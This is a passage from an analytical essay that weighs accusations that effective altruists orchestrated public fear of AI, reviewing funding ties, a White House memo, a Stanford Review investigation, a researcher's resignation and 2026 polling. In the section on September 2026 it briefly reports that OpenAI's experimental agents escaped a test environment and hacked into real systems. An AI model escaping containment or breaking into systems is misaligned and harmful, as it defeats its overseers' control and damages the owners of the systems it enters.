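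Two other new groups that Matsakis described had no known funding from Open Philanthropy. Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The founders of both groups had helped organise effective altruist student groups years earlier, but a shared background can lead people to start similar organisations without a common plan.

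### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November 2025 the accusation had changed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had produced distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose Techdirt article had accused the movement of a bait-and-switch. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

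These donors have plausibly spent $1 billion in total on AI risk, but much of that money pays for technical research rather than publicity. Technical research made up about two-fifths of Coefficient Giving's AI spending in 2025.

Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But China and the United States differ in their governments, news media and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. Better evidence would be a fall in American support for AI after the donors' spending, especially among people who had seen the campaigns.

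Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune in reply that most people worry more about AI causing cheating, bias and lost jobs than about extinction, the risk the billionaires talk about. If he is right, a campaign about extinction is a poor explanation for their distrust.

### The events of September 2026

Calls for a slowdown had begun well before the administration attacked effective altruism by name. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. Later that month, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into real systems. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking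 the government to help slow automated AI development.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September in a post that also accused AI companies of unsafe practices (MPR News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared it would because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

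Within a week, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made their own commitments. Experts assessed these on 14 September in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The same day, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated the phrase he had used the previous year. Scribner reports that the administration thinks this ideology would make the United States fall behind China. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists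 as the enemy.

The following week a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a copy and found that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House had written it. The memo says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls his family's ties to it "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but doesn't link any of them directly to Amodei.

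The claim about a pipeline is partly accurate. Effective altruists paid to train AI safety researchers and advised many young people to enter the field. But the memo is a poor guide to what those people believe. Its intended reader was Trump, and sources told Axios that the president's allies considered Amodei an easy target as the midterm elections approached.

### The Stanford Review's evidence of a plan

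The longest attempt to prove coordination is *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), which the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published on 29 October. Wang alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they exploited *Pacing the Frontier*, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the letter, which had 1,300 signatures by Wang's count. This was coordination, but the letter disclosed it. Wang also claims that the movement was behind the nonprofits. The evidence for Guidelight is mainly its two leaders' histories.

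One of them is Page Hedley, the lawyer who had urged OpenAI's executives in 2017 to avoid an arms race. Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. This is good evidence of long involvement in effective altruism. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so the money is not evidence of why Hedley helped with a letter in 2026.

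The links Wang draws for the other leader, Steven Adler, are much weaker. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls a fellow effective altruist. In April, Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a nonprofit funded mainly by Anthropic. Two donors can support the same committee because they like its candidates, and Wang cites no message or meeting that connects Adler's donation with Anthropic's.

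Wang also finds it suspicious that Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack, and that Jay Obernolte introduced another AI bill later the same day. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign donations and first among Obernolte's. The speed suggests that somebody had prepared, though Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one. If the donations influenced either bill, an AI company would have shaped regulation, which is closer to regulatory capture than to a campaign against the industry.

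Advocates of a slowdown had planned ahead, since they published a detailed proposal twelve days before the disclosure. Most political campaigns prepare policies and then use events to promote them. To show that there was a hidden plan, Wang would need something like drafts, emails or instructions from a funder, dated before the events the advocates exploited.

### Goertzel on Coxon's resignation

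The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that the press misunderstood who Coxon was. Reporters presented him as a programmer who had reconsidered his work and become alarmed. Goertzel says Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined an AI company and chose his moment with the help of the movement's "media manipulation playbook".

In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. The college has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022 for work on the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings. He then spent three years training models at OpenAI and about four months at Anthropic. Goertzel connects this path with 80,000 Hours, which had encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and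 change them from within.

Goertzel concedes that the scholarship figure is "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. If the figure is right, the chain shows acquaintance and one small grant, four years before the resignation, but not that anyone in the movement helped Coxon write the post or choose the date. Goertzel infers such help from the timing, but Coxon also lost his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did.

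The history does affect how much we can learn about AI from the resignation. If Coxon already feared AI in 2021, his fear is weaker evidence of what people discover inside the companies, and reporters should have mentioned his background. Hubinger's agreement is also weaker evidence if he held his views before he took the job.

Coxon's later remarks don't sound like those of someone backed by a powerful organisation. In November he told a Stanford audience that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI. He also called political activism "kind of cringe" and complained that he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

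Critics have found a similar chain in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at news organisations including Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* says the center's donors include Open Philanthropy, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that fellows have gone on to write stories amplifying the donors' concerns. This funding deserves more attention than anyone's old forum account, because readers can't easily tell who is paying a reporter. A fair test would compare the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same publications.

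### Replies from inside the movement

Peter Singer answered the administration on 20 October, calling its attacks "bad faith" and pointing out that its cuts to foreign aid had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. This may discredit the administration, but it doesn't answer the charge. Singer concedes more about the movement's influence than most defenders do, crediting effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. He regards this as a public service and says he is not an "AI doomer".

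Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism attributed some of the hostility to misunderstanding, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". The eNCA report also quotes Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, who thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. The lack of a leader makes central command unlikely but doesn't rule out influence by a dominant funder such as Coefficient Giving.

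Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who joined the movement in the 2010s, denies that its members share a single view of AI. Some people in AI safety put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%, but Olvera calls them a loud minority. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as cybersecurity, computer chips and nuclear risk. William MacAskill was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that takes the most pessimistic view. Many newcomers join AI safety because they care about AI, without any interest in effective altruism.

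Olvera makes an admission that helps the critics. After many conversations, Olvera thinks the pessimistic wing has more people who believe in a real but smaller chance of extinction and "convey certainty to spur action" than people who truly believe the odds are 50% or higher. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, some campaigners are exaggerating on purpose, though each could do so without a common plan.

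### How far the worry extends

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 bear out the Politico poll that Fortune cited, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity:

- Most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.
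- The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 64% in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), a report on an AP-NORC poll.

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so if 63% are worried, that would be more than 160 million people. Singer estimates that the movement has tens of thousands of people worldwide. Nearly all the worried adults must therefore be outside it, though its campaigns could still have made them worried.

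Other answers make that less likely to be the full explanation. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger AI safety campaigners stress most. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 53%, little changed since March despite Coxon's post in between. Coxon complained that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change.

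The worry also varies by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Calling effective altruism a left-wing cult might therefore persuade some Republicans, but more than a quarter of them already hold the view that the attack is meant to discredit.

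It is too early to say that the attacks backfired. Nolan and Forlini suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration's campaign began, and cite the Politico figure. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported the poll's results by 16 September, only a day or two after the Defense Department's post, so the campaign had hardly had time to change anyone's mind.

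### Servants of the industry or its enemies

In their strongest forms, the two accusations contradict each other, because effective altruists would not invent a danger to help companies sell AI while also trying to shut those companies down. Yet critics have described the same fellowships in both ways. One government watchdog complained to the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The same article linked the fellows to limits on what chipmakers can sell.

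Part of the contradiction disappears because the same policy can hurt some companies and help others. The GAIN AI Act would cost Nvidia some foreign sales but could help American AI companies that want more chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump make both charges, accusing "doomers" of impeding American progress and of promoting regulation that would benefit Anthropic. Even a single company can end up on both sides, as OpenAI did when its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call for a slowdown five months later.

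Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI had only accelerated it, and were on course to do so again. The movement's early support for OpenAI and Anthropic fits that argument. If this argument is right, the movement's critics on both sides are partly right, because it meant to restrain the AI industry but ended up helping it.

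Both charges are weaker when they treat the network as one body with one purpose. Weiss-Blatt names Buterin among the donors, but he publicly disagrees with Scott Alexander, one of his heroes since he was a teenager, over whether worried employees should quit AI companies. Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from seeking a large coalition to relying on a small one. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has funded, backs the magazine that published Williams's article, so anyone tracing grants would place the article inside the network it attacks.
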